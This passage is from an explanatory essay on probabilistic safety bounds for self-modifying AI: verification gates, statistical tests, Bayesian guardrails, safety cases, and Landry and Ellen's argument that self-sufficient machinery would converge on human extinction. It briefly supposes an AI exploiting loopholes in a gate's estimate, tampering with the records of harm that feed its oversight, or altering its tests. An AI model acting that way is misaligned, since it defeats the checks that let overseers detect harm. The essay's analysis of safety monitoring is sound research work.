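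The number ε means little without a horizon. A risk of one in a million per century is small. But an AI that modifies itself a thousand times a day makes a million modifications in under three years, so a risk of one in a million per modification adds up to a far larger risk over a century.

### How small risks accumulate

Suppose each modification independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n modifications is

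1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

If p is one in a million, the chance is about 1% after 10,000 modifications, 63% after a million and 95% after three million.

The total risk grows more slowly if the modifications tend to fail together. If they all share one hidden flaw, which is either present from the start or absent, a million modifications may be no riskier than one. Whether or not the failures are independent, the total risk from n modifications that each fail with probability p is at most np, which is called the *union bound*. For a million modifications at one in a million each, this bound is 1, which is useless because no probability can be higher than 1.

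An AI might also become more careful over time. Let pₙ be the risk of modification n, given that no catastrophe has happened before it. The chance of never having a catastrophe is the infinite product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If every pₙ is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite:

1. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), the chance of surviving n modifications is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)). If the sum grows without limit, this chance falls to zero.
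2. If the sum is finite, the risks after some point add up to less than 1/2. By the union bound, the chance of surviving all of those is more than 1/2. The chance of surviving the finitely many earlier ones is also positive, and so is the product of the two.

Even if the risk pₙ from each modification shrinks towards zero, a catastrophe can be certain in the long run. If pₙ = 1/(n + 1), for example, the chance of surviving n modifications is 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero as n grows. A finite sum of risks guarantees a positive chance of never having a catastrophe, but that chance may be 50% or lower. If pₙ = 1/(n + 1)², the sum is about 0.64 and the chance is 1/2. Developers could make the chance at least 99% by keeping the sum below 0.01.

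The allowed risk could, for example, be 0.5% for the first modification and halve with each one after that. The limit for the twentieth modification would then be about one in 100 million. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the modification meets this limit would take about 300 million independent trials without a failure.

### Supermartingale certificates

For a system that involves chance, the counterpart of a barrier certificate is a *supermartingale certificate*. This is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to each state so that:

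1. V is at least 1 at every unsafe state;
2. from every other state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from a state s is then at most V(s). If the system is stopped when it first becomes unsafe, the expected value of V after any number of steps is still at most V(s). Because V is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the histories that have become unsafe contribute at least their total probability to this expected value, so that probability can't exceed V(s). This is a form of *Ville's inequality*.

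A barrier certificate forbids every step across a threshold, whereas V may rise on some steps if it falls enough on others. Suppose the fish tank has a faulty heater. Each hour the water cools by one degree with probability 2/3 and warms by one degree with probability 1/3. If the water is d degrees below the danger point of 31, let V = 2^(−d). Its expected value after an hour is

(2/3)·2^(−d−1) + (1/3)·2^(−d+1) = 2^(−d),

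so V meets the second condition. At 21 degrees, d is 10, and the chance of ever reaching 31 is at most 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. An exclusion proof is impossible, since the water might warm for ten hours in a row.

In this model, however, the water can go on cooling forever. If it instead stops cooling at a room temperature of 11 degrees, it will keep returning to the same few temperatures until a run of warm hours takes it to 31, which eventually happens with probability 1. The certificate then fails at 11 degrees, because V can still rise there but can no longer fall.

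A bound for a limited time is still possible. If the expected value of V rises by at most c in each step, the chance of becoming unsafe within n steps is at most V(s) + cn. In the cold room, c is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which gives a bound of 0.13% for a thousand hours and 32% for a million. A bound for unlimited time requires the system to keep getting safer or to settle in states from which it can't reach disaster. Nayebi's corrigibility guarantees avoid this requirement by covering a finite number of rounds.

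### A gate with a risk budget

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, applies the finite-sum condition to a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed modification. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts proposal n if it is unsafe, and let aₙ be the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens requires that:

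1. the sum of the δₙ is finite;
2. the sum of the aₙ is infinite.

The first condition limits the risk, and the second rules out a gate that eventually stops accepting anything. Scrivens mistakenly writes at one point that the first condition makes the system "almost surely safe", when it ensures only a positive chance of safety. A companion paper, Scrivens (2026), *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, states this correctly.

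The main theorem concerns gates that judge a modification by features in which safe and unsafe proposals overlap. For such a gate,

aₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β,

where C and β are constants that depend on the overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. A gate that accepts fewer unsafe proposals must then accept fewer safe ones too. For example, if δₙ = 1/n² and β = 2/3, then aₙ is at most C/n^(4/3). These numbers have a finite sum, so the gate meets the first condition but not the second.

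This argument works if δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. It also assumes continuous parameters and, in its basic form, an unchanging mix of proposals. If δₙ falls more slowly, as 1/(n ln² n) does, its sum can still be finite, and Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible gate may then meet both conditions.

Scrivens calculates the most that such a gate can achieve in a limited number of steps. In the main example, the features of safe and unsafe proposals follow normal distributions whose averages are one standard deviation apart. If the gate may accept 1% of unsafe proposals, it can accept about 9% of safe ones. If it may accept only one unsafe proposal in a million, it can accept about 0.009% of safe ones. Over a million steps with a total risk budget of 1, this adds up to about 87 accepted improvements. A proof-based gate would accept about 500,000, assuming it accepts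 half of all safe proposals.

A budget of 1 allows up to one expected unsafe acceptance. If every proposal were unsafe and the gate's errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe acceptance would be 63%. If half were unsafe, the chance would be 39%, and the gate would accept about 44 safe proposals instead of the 87 it would accept if all were safe. This budget may suit a system whose mistakes people can repair, but it is far too large if a single mistake could cause extinction.

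The gap between 87 and 500,000 also depends on how far apart the two distributions are. The same formula gives about 3,000 when they are two standard deviations apart and about 600,000 when they are five apart, which is more than the assumed total for the proof-based gate. In three simulated robot tasks, Scrivens measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09, so the features there predicted safety poorly. These totals count any safe modification as an "improvement", even one that makes the system no better.

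Scrivens's theorem supports the conclusion that a safety gate needs information that separates safe modifications from unsafe ones, which is narrower than Scrivens's own conclusion that gates should verify rather than classify. In Scrivens's framework, a system's full parameters determine whether it is safe, so safe and unsafe modifications overlap only when the gate reduces those parameters to a few features. A classifier that used better features could avoid the bound without proving that modifications are safe.

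### Accepting only nearby versions

The proof-based gate in these papers starts from a version known to be safe with some margin m. It also uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how much the system's behavior can change per unit change in its parameters. The gate accepts a new version only if its parameters are less than m/L from the original ones. The behavior then changes by less than m, so the new version is safe.

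Suppose the fish-tank water peaks at 28 degrees, three below the danger point, and raising the switch-off point by one degree raises the peak by at most one degree. The gate can then accept any increase in the switch-off point of less than three degrees without another simulation. To go further, it has to check the new controller and calculate a new distance, a procedure Scrivens calls *ball chaining*.

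Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by fine-tuning 147,456 added parameters on Wikipedia text. All 50 randomly chosen modifications within the permitted distance were safe by the test's definition. The gate accepted an estimated 35.2% of safe modifications. Of 100 modifications outside the permitted distance, which the gate would have rejected, 92 were also safe.

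The guarantee depends on L, which Scrivens estimated from 100 random changes and multiplied by five as a precaution. Those changes could have missed a rare direction in which the behavior changes much faster, and a system looking for a loophole might find such a direction. The formula m/L gave a distance of about 97, but Scrivens reduced it to 2.53 to keep the demonstration meaningful. For some much smaller networks, the companion paper derives limits mathematically.

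"Safe" meant that the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. A model that gave fluent instructions for making a pathogen could pass this test. Perplexity depends on the model's predictions on a fixed set of texts, whereas extinction depends on what people and other machines do with the output over many years. A proof about extinction would need a value of L that connects parameters to those events, and nobody knows how to calculate one.

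In the companion paper's test of a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the result depended heavily on how safety was defined. When the safety check used ten prompts, the model passed all 42 full checks during 200 training steps. When it used 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and was unsafe by that definition at the end. The distance rule accepted about three-quarters of the steps in both cases.

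Eighteen classifiers in the same paper failed to meet the two conditions on a small robot controller. One accepted 37% of unsafe modifications and 42% of safe ones. Another began rejecting everything after 42 steps. But the distance-based gate was tested on modifications about 30 times smaller than the classifiers were, and it would have accepted fewer than one in a million of the larger ones. Ball chaining can add up many small changes, although in one experiment with obstacles the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001. One of that experiment's five runs accepted six unsafe modifications in 400 checks, which a valid bound would have ruled out.

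Scrivens describes the theoretical paper as a preprint and discusses how to split it for a future journal submission. The paper's central inequality is standard and easy to check, but independent researchers would need to examine the broader claims and repeat the experiments.

### An error budget for test results

The Gödel machine requires a proof that a rewrite is useful. According to Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, this proof also takes into account all further self-modifications that the rewrite affects. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. Its Statistical Gödel Machine runs the current and proposed versions under matching conditions and accepts the proposed one only if the evidence for an improvement is strong enough.

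One version of the test calculates a lower limit for the average improvement:

observed average − (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here n is the number of independent comparisons, a and b are the smallest and largest possible differences in score, and δ is the permitted chance of error. The machine accepts the proposal if this limit is above zero. When there are many proposals, it divides a total permitted chance of error among them. By the union bound, the chance of ever accepting a harmful proposal is then at most that total.

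In a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled images, the machine had a budget of 10% and considered ten rounds of changes to a training procedure. It accepted one, which raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 runs. On another image collection, the machine rejected a change that looked 2.9 percentage points better in a first screening but was about four points worse in longer runs.

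The screening test can also be run as a series of bets. The machine starts with a stake of 1 and, at each comparison, bets that the proposed modification is better. If the modification is no better, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.1, the machine accepts the modification if the stake reaches 10.

The published version is flawed because Wu and colleagues carry the stake over from one proposal to the next. A real improvement could raise the stake to 30, and a harmful proposal could then lower it to 15 and still be accepted. Restarting the stake at 1 for each proposal and dividing the error budget among proposals would avoid this.

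Even without the flaw, "harmful" would mean only that a modification fails to improve a chosen score. The tests must be representative, and the system must not be able to alter them or the budget. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a higher score would not show that the new version or any successor it might install is safe.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* that limiting the chance of even one bad update can block too many good ones. Their gate, TRUST, instead limits the expected proportion of bad updates among those it accepts. On question-answering and programming tasks, 2.78% of the updates TRUST accepted made performance worse, compared with 45.59% for a gate that accepted any update with a higher score. The guarantee assumes a limit on the bias from reusing test questions. It also allows updates that lower the score by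 less than a chosen amount, and these losses can add up.

Tolerating a small share of bad updates may be reasonable for ordinary software, since later updates can make up for them, but it is the wrong target for preventing extinction. If 5% of a thousand accepted updates are bad, that is 50 bad updates, and one fatal update is enough to cause extinction. Wu and colleagues limit the chance of accepting any bad update because one harmful change can do permanent damage.

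### Uncertainty between models

A bound on risk usually assumes one world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, considers an AI that is uncertain which of many candidate theories of the world is true. Each theory starts with a *prior* weight, its probability before any observations, and observations update this to a *posterior* weight. Before each action, a guardrail checks whether any plausible theory predicts a high chance of harm.

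Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they put the chance that an action causes harm at 0%, 1% and 40%. The weighted average is about 0.5%. The cautious guardrail instead uses the highest risk under any theory that counts as plausible. If the third theory counts as plausible, the estimate is 40%.

The guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 5%, it would drop the third theory and estimate the risk at only 1%. With α at 0.5%, it would keep all three.

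Misleading observations can temporarily make the true theory look unlikely. But the inverse of its posterior weight is a supermartingale, so the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. If α is less than δ times that prior weight, the guardrail keeps the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever the guardrail keeps the true theory, its risk estimate is at least as high as the true risk. These results hold even if the AI's actions affect what it observes.

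The proof assumes that the true theory is on a countable list and has a prior weight above zero. Choosing α also requires a lower limit on that weight. For example, if the weight is one in a thousand and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100,000. Nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, and if α is too large, the guarantee no longer applies. The calculation must also be accurate, although the paper leaves open how to do it efficiently and how to correct for errors.

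Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected nearly every action. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed a 10% risk per action. At that rate, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is about 93%.

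A long-term guarantee therefore also needs a limit on the combined risk of the actions. The total risk is at most δ plus the sum of the risks allowed for each action. If δ is 1% and each of a thousand actions is allowed a risk of one in a million, the total is at most 1.1%.

The recording of harm can also fail. A theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts only recorded harm make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the record. After that, the observations favor the wrong theory. The paper suggests treating tampering itself as harm, so that the AI avoids the first instance.

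### Where a number for extinction could come from

Suppose developers prove that the chance of extinction is at most one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. If extinction would have a 10% chance in that case, the omission adds a risk of

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. This is a million times the proven limit. Improving the proof from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

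The 1% and the 10% can't come from the proof. In aviation, engineers can count component failures, combine the rates and check the result against a long record of flights. For extinction, they may be able to measure how often a computer or lock fails, but they have no comparable record to check the total against. Experts can estimate the chance that something is missing from the model, but their estimates are judgements and may all overlook the same thing.

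Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, observes that the tolerable probability of a disaster shrinks as its possible damage grows, but rare disasters leave too little data to estimate their probability. This is a serious problem for any numerical guarantee about extinction. Yao goes further and claims that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible because people can't list every safety rule. That conclusion does not follow, since the weak aquarium heater would limit a learning controller without any such list.

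Probability bounds can help developers compare designs. If two systems rely on the same assumptions about the world, the one whose proven bound on the probability of extinction is ten times lower may be the better choice. But developers should report the bound together with the chance that those assumptions are wrong. That chance does not necessarily grow with each modification, because all the modifications may rely on the same mistaken assumption, but it can grow if the AI moves into situations the model was not designed to cover.

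### Safety cases

Developers and regulators usually have to decide even when no proof is available. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes *safety cases* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses them for the most advanced AI systems and uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. It applies this standard to both developing a system, including training it, and deploying it.

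In September 2026, OpenAI proposed writing safety cases before frontier training begins. These would come earlier than the assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which cover models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. Because there is no finished model to test before training, the case has to rely on evidence such as results from earlier models, the security of the computers and plans for stopping the run.

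A safety case can combine such evidence with expert judgement and mathematical proofs. For example, one branch of the case might be an argument that an AI cannot copy itself to another computer. A proof could cover the software that controls the network, security tests could cover the hardware, and staff records could support a claim about who has access. A program can check the proof, but people have to judge whether the other evidence is strong enough and whether the branches cover every important danger.

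The four premises behind an exclusion proof would appear as claims in the case, each with its own evidence and objections. This makes a decision possible despite uncertainty about the world model. However, two competent reviewers can disagree about the same case, and new evidence can overturn a case they both accepted.

Developers of a self-modifying AI would have to write either a new safety case for each version or a single case for the process that admits new versions. A single case would have to set a risk budget for the whole series of versions and give a reason to believe that the process can keep the total risk within it.

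## The argument that extinction cannot be excluded in the physical world

Probability bounds and safety cases depend on some guarantee about a self-modifying AI being possible, even if it is weaker than a proof. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, argues that no such guarantee is possible for an AI that can sustain itself without people. Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor, has explained the argument to AI safety researchers. Landry's argument is about what machines do to the physical world over decades and centuries. He concludes that a self-sustaining AI would eventually cause human extinction, however people designed it.

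### What an impossibility proof would have to show

Ellen quotes a passage that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, wrote in 2006. According to Yudkowsky, a proof that safe AI is impossible would have to establish one of two things:

1. An AI cannot copy itself to new hardware, or modify itself, in such a way that people can know its decision system will stay stable, with a low total probability of failure over many rounds.
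2. Nobody can knowably and stably tie the AI's decisions to the consequences that its programmers intended, as the AI's changing world model represents them.

These are roughly the negatives of an earlier plan. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a 2005 message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky divided the design of a "Friendly AI" into four problems: to specify a class of invariants that a self-improving AI can provably stay within, to build an AI that proves it follows a given invariant, to find a verifiable way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and to "intend something good".

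The claim about self-modification is doubtful. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about the 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, points out that if the axioms are true, mathematical proofs have no significant independent chance of failing at each step.

Physical copying carries a risk each time, since a memory chip can flip a bit. But if an AI stores three copies of its code and takes a majority vote, a bit comes out wrong only when at least two copies fail at the same place. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing there, that happens about three times in a trillion. Adding more copies over time could keep the total risk small even over an unlimited number of rounds, provided the faults are independent.

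The claim about consequences covers only what the AI's world model represents. An AI could pursue exactly the consequences its programmers intended and still poison the air with a by-product that its model leaves out. Landry and Ellen's argument is mainly about such effects.

### Five stages of control

Landry and Ellen define general AI as *self-sufficient learning machinery*. It operates, maintains and produces its own parts without human help, and it keeps learning. To stay safe, it would have to control its effects on the world by repeating five stages:

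1. detect what is happening through sensors;
2. model the surroundings from those readings;
3. simulate how effects will spread;
4. compare the predicted effects with what people need;
5. correct the harmful ones.

Each stage is incomplete. Sensors miss effects that are distant or too small to measure, and a model has to leave out most of what the sensors record. A simulation may run more slowly than the events it is meant to predict, and a correction may come too late. Small errors can grow into large ones, and the machinery cannot fully predict its own future code, because that code depends on inputs the machinery has not yet received.

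Ellen draws two conclusions from this. *Uncontainability* means that nobody can establish, by any method, that the AI's long-term chance of causing human extinction is below some reasonable limit. *Convergence* means that this chance approaches 100% over time.

An AI could be uncontainable in this sense and never hurt anyone, because uncontainability is a claim about what people can establish. Convergence is a claim about what will happen, but without a rate it says little about any particular century. If the chance of extinction within t years were

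1 − e^(−t/1,000,000),

it would approach 100%, yet it would be only about 0.01% after a hundred years. Over unlimited time, human extinction may be certain without AI as well. Ellen therefore gives a timescale. He says that in practice "long term" means decades to centuries, and he reports Landry's estimate that the process would take less than 500 years.

### Incomplete control can be enough

Ellen acknowledges that all control is incomplete. He says the question is whether at least as much control is possible as is necessary.

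One of the results he cites, the *law of requisite variety*, shows why this matters. Suppose a controller has 10 possible responses to 100 possible disturbances, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The controller must use the same response for at least 10 disturbances, so at least 10 outcomes remain possible and it cannot hold the system to one. But if 10 or more outcomes are acceptable, the law doesn't rule out keeping the system within that set. The fish-tank controller has only two responses, on and off, and it keeps the fish alive because they do well at more than one temperature.

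Ellen also argues that the shortfalls of the five stages multiply. If each stage handles 90% of a deviation, together they remove 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and leave 41%. Whether the remainder accumulates depends on how fast deviations grow between corrections. Let d be the deviation, let g be the factor by which it grows, and let each round add one new unit:

d′ = 0.41·g·d + 1.

The deviation settles at about 1.7 units when g = 1 and at about 5.6 when g = 2. It grows without limit only when g is above about 2.4. The argument would need to show that the relevant effects on the world also grow without limit.

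The calculation does favor the controller in one respect, because it assumes that every kind of deviation gets some correction. A fish-tank controller with only a thermometer removes none of the ammonia. But bacteria in an established aquarium break ammonia down, so it does not always build up. Some industrial by-products also break down in the environment, while others persist for centuries. Landry and Ellen are right that an AI could cause harm its designers never thought to measure, but a proof would need to identify effects that nothing else removes.

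### Why Landry and Ellen expect extinction

Uncontrolled effects might be harmless, so the claim of certain extinction needs a further argument. Landry and Ellen call it *substrate-needs convergence*, where "substrate" means the material a machine is made of:

1. Hardware wears out, so self-sufficient machinery has to keep making replacement parts.
2. Some parts and pieces of code have side effects that help produce or maintain more of the same kind.
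3. Those kinds become more common.
4. Machines need different physical conditions from people. For example, making chips takes temperatures above 1,400 degrees, and computers run best in the cold.
5. The surroundings therefore change in ways that suit machines, until people can no longer survive.

No AI has to want this outcome. Ellen compares the process to how hair-like growths on dinosaurs became feathers and then wings without any dinosaur planning to fly. He expects selection among machines to be much faster than biological evolution, because machines can copy code accurately, build new hardware in days to months and reuse functions people have already developed.

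The third step requires harmful components to multiply faster than inspections remove them. If one kind of component makes 10% more copies of itself per generation than the others, but inspections remove 20% of them, its numbers relative to the others change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 each generation, and it dies out. If inspections cannot detect its harmful side effect, nothing removes it. Starting at one in a million, it becomes as common as the other kinds after about 145 generations. Ellen also argues that correcting the errors a system can detect leaves the undetectable ones to spread.

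Selection also works only on differences that copies inherit. If a factory makes every chip from one checked design, a chip with a useful defect does not pass the defect on. A learning system that revises its own designs would pass on more differences, although a fixed checker outside the system could limit which revisions the system adopts.

The last two steps are weaker. A furnace can run at 1,400 degrees without heating the rest of the building to that temperature, let alone the planet. A computer can work without breathable air, but that doesn't mean it needs the air to be unbreathable. Machines competing for land, energy and materials could well make the Earth uninhabitable, but the difference between their physical needs and those of humans doesn't make this inevitable.

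In a discussion on LessWrong, a critic who considered the ecological perspective valuable similarly objected that machines could use the rest of the solar system or live in symbiosis with biological life. The critic argued that intelligent beings can resist doing things that would benefit them, since children can be taught to use a toilet and most Hindus in India have never accepted eating cattle. An AI could likewise have an instinct against pollution, and a civilization of AIs could have a culture that protects the Earth.

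Ellen replied that children depend on adults and evolved to learn from them, while self-sufficient machinery would not depend on people. He said that cattle need nearly the same environment as humans, and that a few thousand years of religious custom is a short time in evolution. He also argued that a population of machine components cannot decide to leave, any more than an invasive species can decide to leave Australia. If most of the machines went into space, those that stayed could still spread.

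The critic also suggested enough redundant safeguards that extinction would require all of them to fail at once. Ellen answered that redundancy works in aircraft because engineers know what has to be kept safe and conditions are fairly stable, whereas learning machinery keeps changing in ways its original safeguards were not designed for. This is a good reason to distrust a fixed set of safeguards, but it does not rule out a system that could update its safeguards in time.

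Another critic pointed out that semiconductor factories are already highly automated, yet their errors do not accumulate until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice and correct them. Ellen replied that these factories also depend on a human economy. If they killed too many people, workers would refuse to run them and suppliers would stop delivering. Self-sufficient machinery would lack that restraint and have only its own control system. Ellen is right that this difference is important, but it shows only that one safeguard would disappear.

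### The hashiness model

To make uncontainability easier to check, Landry developed a simpler model over five conversations with the futures researcher Anders Sandberg. The model is named after *hash functions*, whose output changes completely when one character of the input changes.

The model represents the AI as a function that turns one string of bits into another. It describes this function by the size of the circuit needed to compute it and by its *hashiness*, which is how thoroughly it mixes information. A small set of outputs represents the circumstances people can survive in. To keep the output in this set, a control system has to find a condition on the inputs that guarantees it. If the function mixes its inputs thoroughly enough, no simple condition will.

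For example, a heater might have ten switches and be on whenever an odd number of them are up. A condition that covers only some of the switches cannot guarantee that the heater stays off, because even if nine are fixed, the tenth can still turn it on.

But a condition on all ten switches, "an even number are up", is easy to check. A person who sets the tenth switch after seeing the other nine can always keep the heater off too, so feedback can succeed where fixing most of the inputs in advance fails. Real hash functions are much harder to control, because cryptographers design them to have no shortcut as simple as counting.

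If the world responded to an AI's actions like a hash function, the danger would be serious. If 99.9% of outputs were safe and each were effectively an independent random draw, the chance that 10,000 outputs were all safe would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000.

Real systems do not have to behave this way. If a program computes a hash and prints only its last digit, the output is always a single digit, however thorough the mixing was. Similarly, no command from a controller can make the weak aquarium heater deliver more than 50 watts.

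An AI also couldn't mine ore or build a chip factory if the results of its actions were as unpredictable as the output of a hash function. The machinery in Landry's argument must be able to predict and control enough of the world to maintain an industrial economy. Landry and Ellen could answer that running an economy requires control over far fewer effects than keeping people alive. That may be true, but a proof of the theorem would have to include a proof of this claim.

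Sandberg said the hashiness model would ideally be one that "can be analysed rigorously", and the project planned to draft at least one paper within months. As of October 2026, no theorem from it appears to have been published. One critic expected the eventual result to resemble Rice's theorem, with assumptions too strong for it to reveal much about AI. Ellen says the aim is to use conservative assumptions about how hash-like the AI is and how hard it is to keep the environment survivable.

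### A proof of extinction also needs a model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also start from the complexity of the world, but they argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because people and their surroundings are complex systems that no achievable model can capture well enough. If they are right, the machinery that Landry and Ellen fear will never exist.

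Landgrebe and Smith reject one reply that relies on the *Church-Turing-Deutsch principle*, which states that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Even if the principle is true, it would be little help to a safety proof, because the simulation may be far too large for anyone to build. Their own conclusion doesn't show that AI is safe either, because a machine could fall well short of general intelligence, as they understand it, and still help somebody make a pathogen.

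If nobody can model an open-ended world well enough to prove that people survive, it is hard to see how anyone could prove that they all die. The convergence claim is a derivation in the earlier sense, with extinction as the outcome, so it has to cover every possible history, including those in which the machines move to Mercury, protect the Earth as a nature reserve or break down before doing much damage.

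A proof of convergence could avoid predicting each of these histories by showing that, from every state in which people are alive, the chance of extinction within the next century is at least some fixed number p above zero. The chance of surviving n centuries would then be at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero. But a single reachable state from which people could live on safely forever would refute the premise. To rule out such a state, Landry and Ellen would need a sound world model, and they say a safety proof cannot have one.

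Ellen compares long-term safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can reject such machines without examining each design because conservation of energy applies to all of them, and experiments have confirmed it in many kinds of system. An equally general argument about AI would need a quantity that measures how much control is possible and how much is necessary. Ellen says that selection acts on far more physical effects than any control system can track, and calls this a "fundamental inequality". But comparing the number of effects is not enough, because a wall can stop thousands of different gusts of wind without tracking any of them.

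Uncontainability is the claim that no possible method can guarantee safety, including methods that nobody has invented. Defending it does not require a proof that everyone will die, but it is much harder to defend than the claim that nobody has yet established an acceptable bound on the risk.

Ellen thinks the burden of proof lies with people who say engineers can remove the risk of extinction. That is reasonable when a developer asks for permission to build a dangerous machine. He also asks critics to show that selection among machine parts is simple enough to model and control. If they cannot, safety remains unproven, but their failure does not prove that extinction would follow.

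### The dispute over unpublished reasoning

Landry has written much of his reasoning in precise analytical language and computer programs instead of standard mathematical notation. Ellen says that most parts of the argument are formalized but that other researchers could not easily check them in this form.

Some researchers regard this as a warning sign. According to Ellen, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano skimmed an overview of the work and judged it "crankery". Another critic read about 50 pages of Landry's articles and found them reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident. This critic objected to calling an informal argument a "proof" and to the reliance on a 517-page book of Landry's metaphysics. The critic argued that anyone who claims a scientific result has to present it in a clear and standard way, because otherwise anybody could write something impenetrable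 and dismiss every objection as a misunderstanding.

Ellen accepted part of the criticism. He and Landry now write "formal reasoning" instead of "proof". He agreed that it would be too much to ask people to learn a whole system of metaphysics first, and said he was therefore translating the argument into more familiar terms. But he objected that critics had judged the conclusion and the style without following the steps, and that researchers whose careers depend on AI safety being possible have a motive to reject the result. He also pointed out that philosophers and software engineers write formal arguments without ordinary mathematical notation, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported Landry's work with a $170,000 grant.

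Researchers may well be biased in this way and may have overlooked a good argument because its author was an outsider. But neither possibility is evidence that the argument is valid, nor is a grant. Other people cannot verify a theorem without its definitions, assumptions and steps.

Another commenter proposed a smaller test: build a simulation with many interacting agents that shows the claimed effect, so that others could look for the point where it stops resembling reality. Ellen replied that a simulation could estimate a factor in the argument, but that a proof includes only what follows logically. He calls everything else assessment. He then outlined the reasoning. One step is that a general AI, if allowed to continue existing, will inevitably develop certain behaviors, including changing its surroundings to favor the production of more hardware. According to Ellen, Landry says most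 people would classify this step as an assessment.
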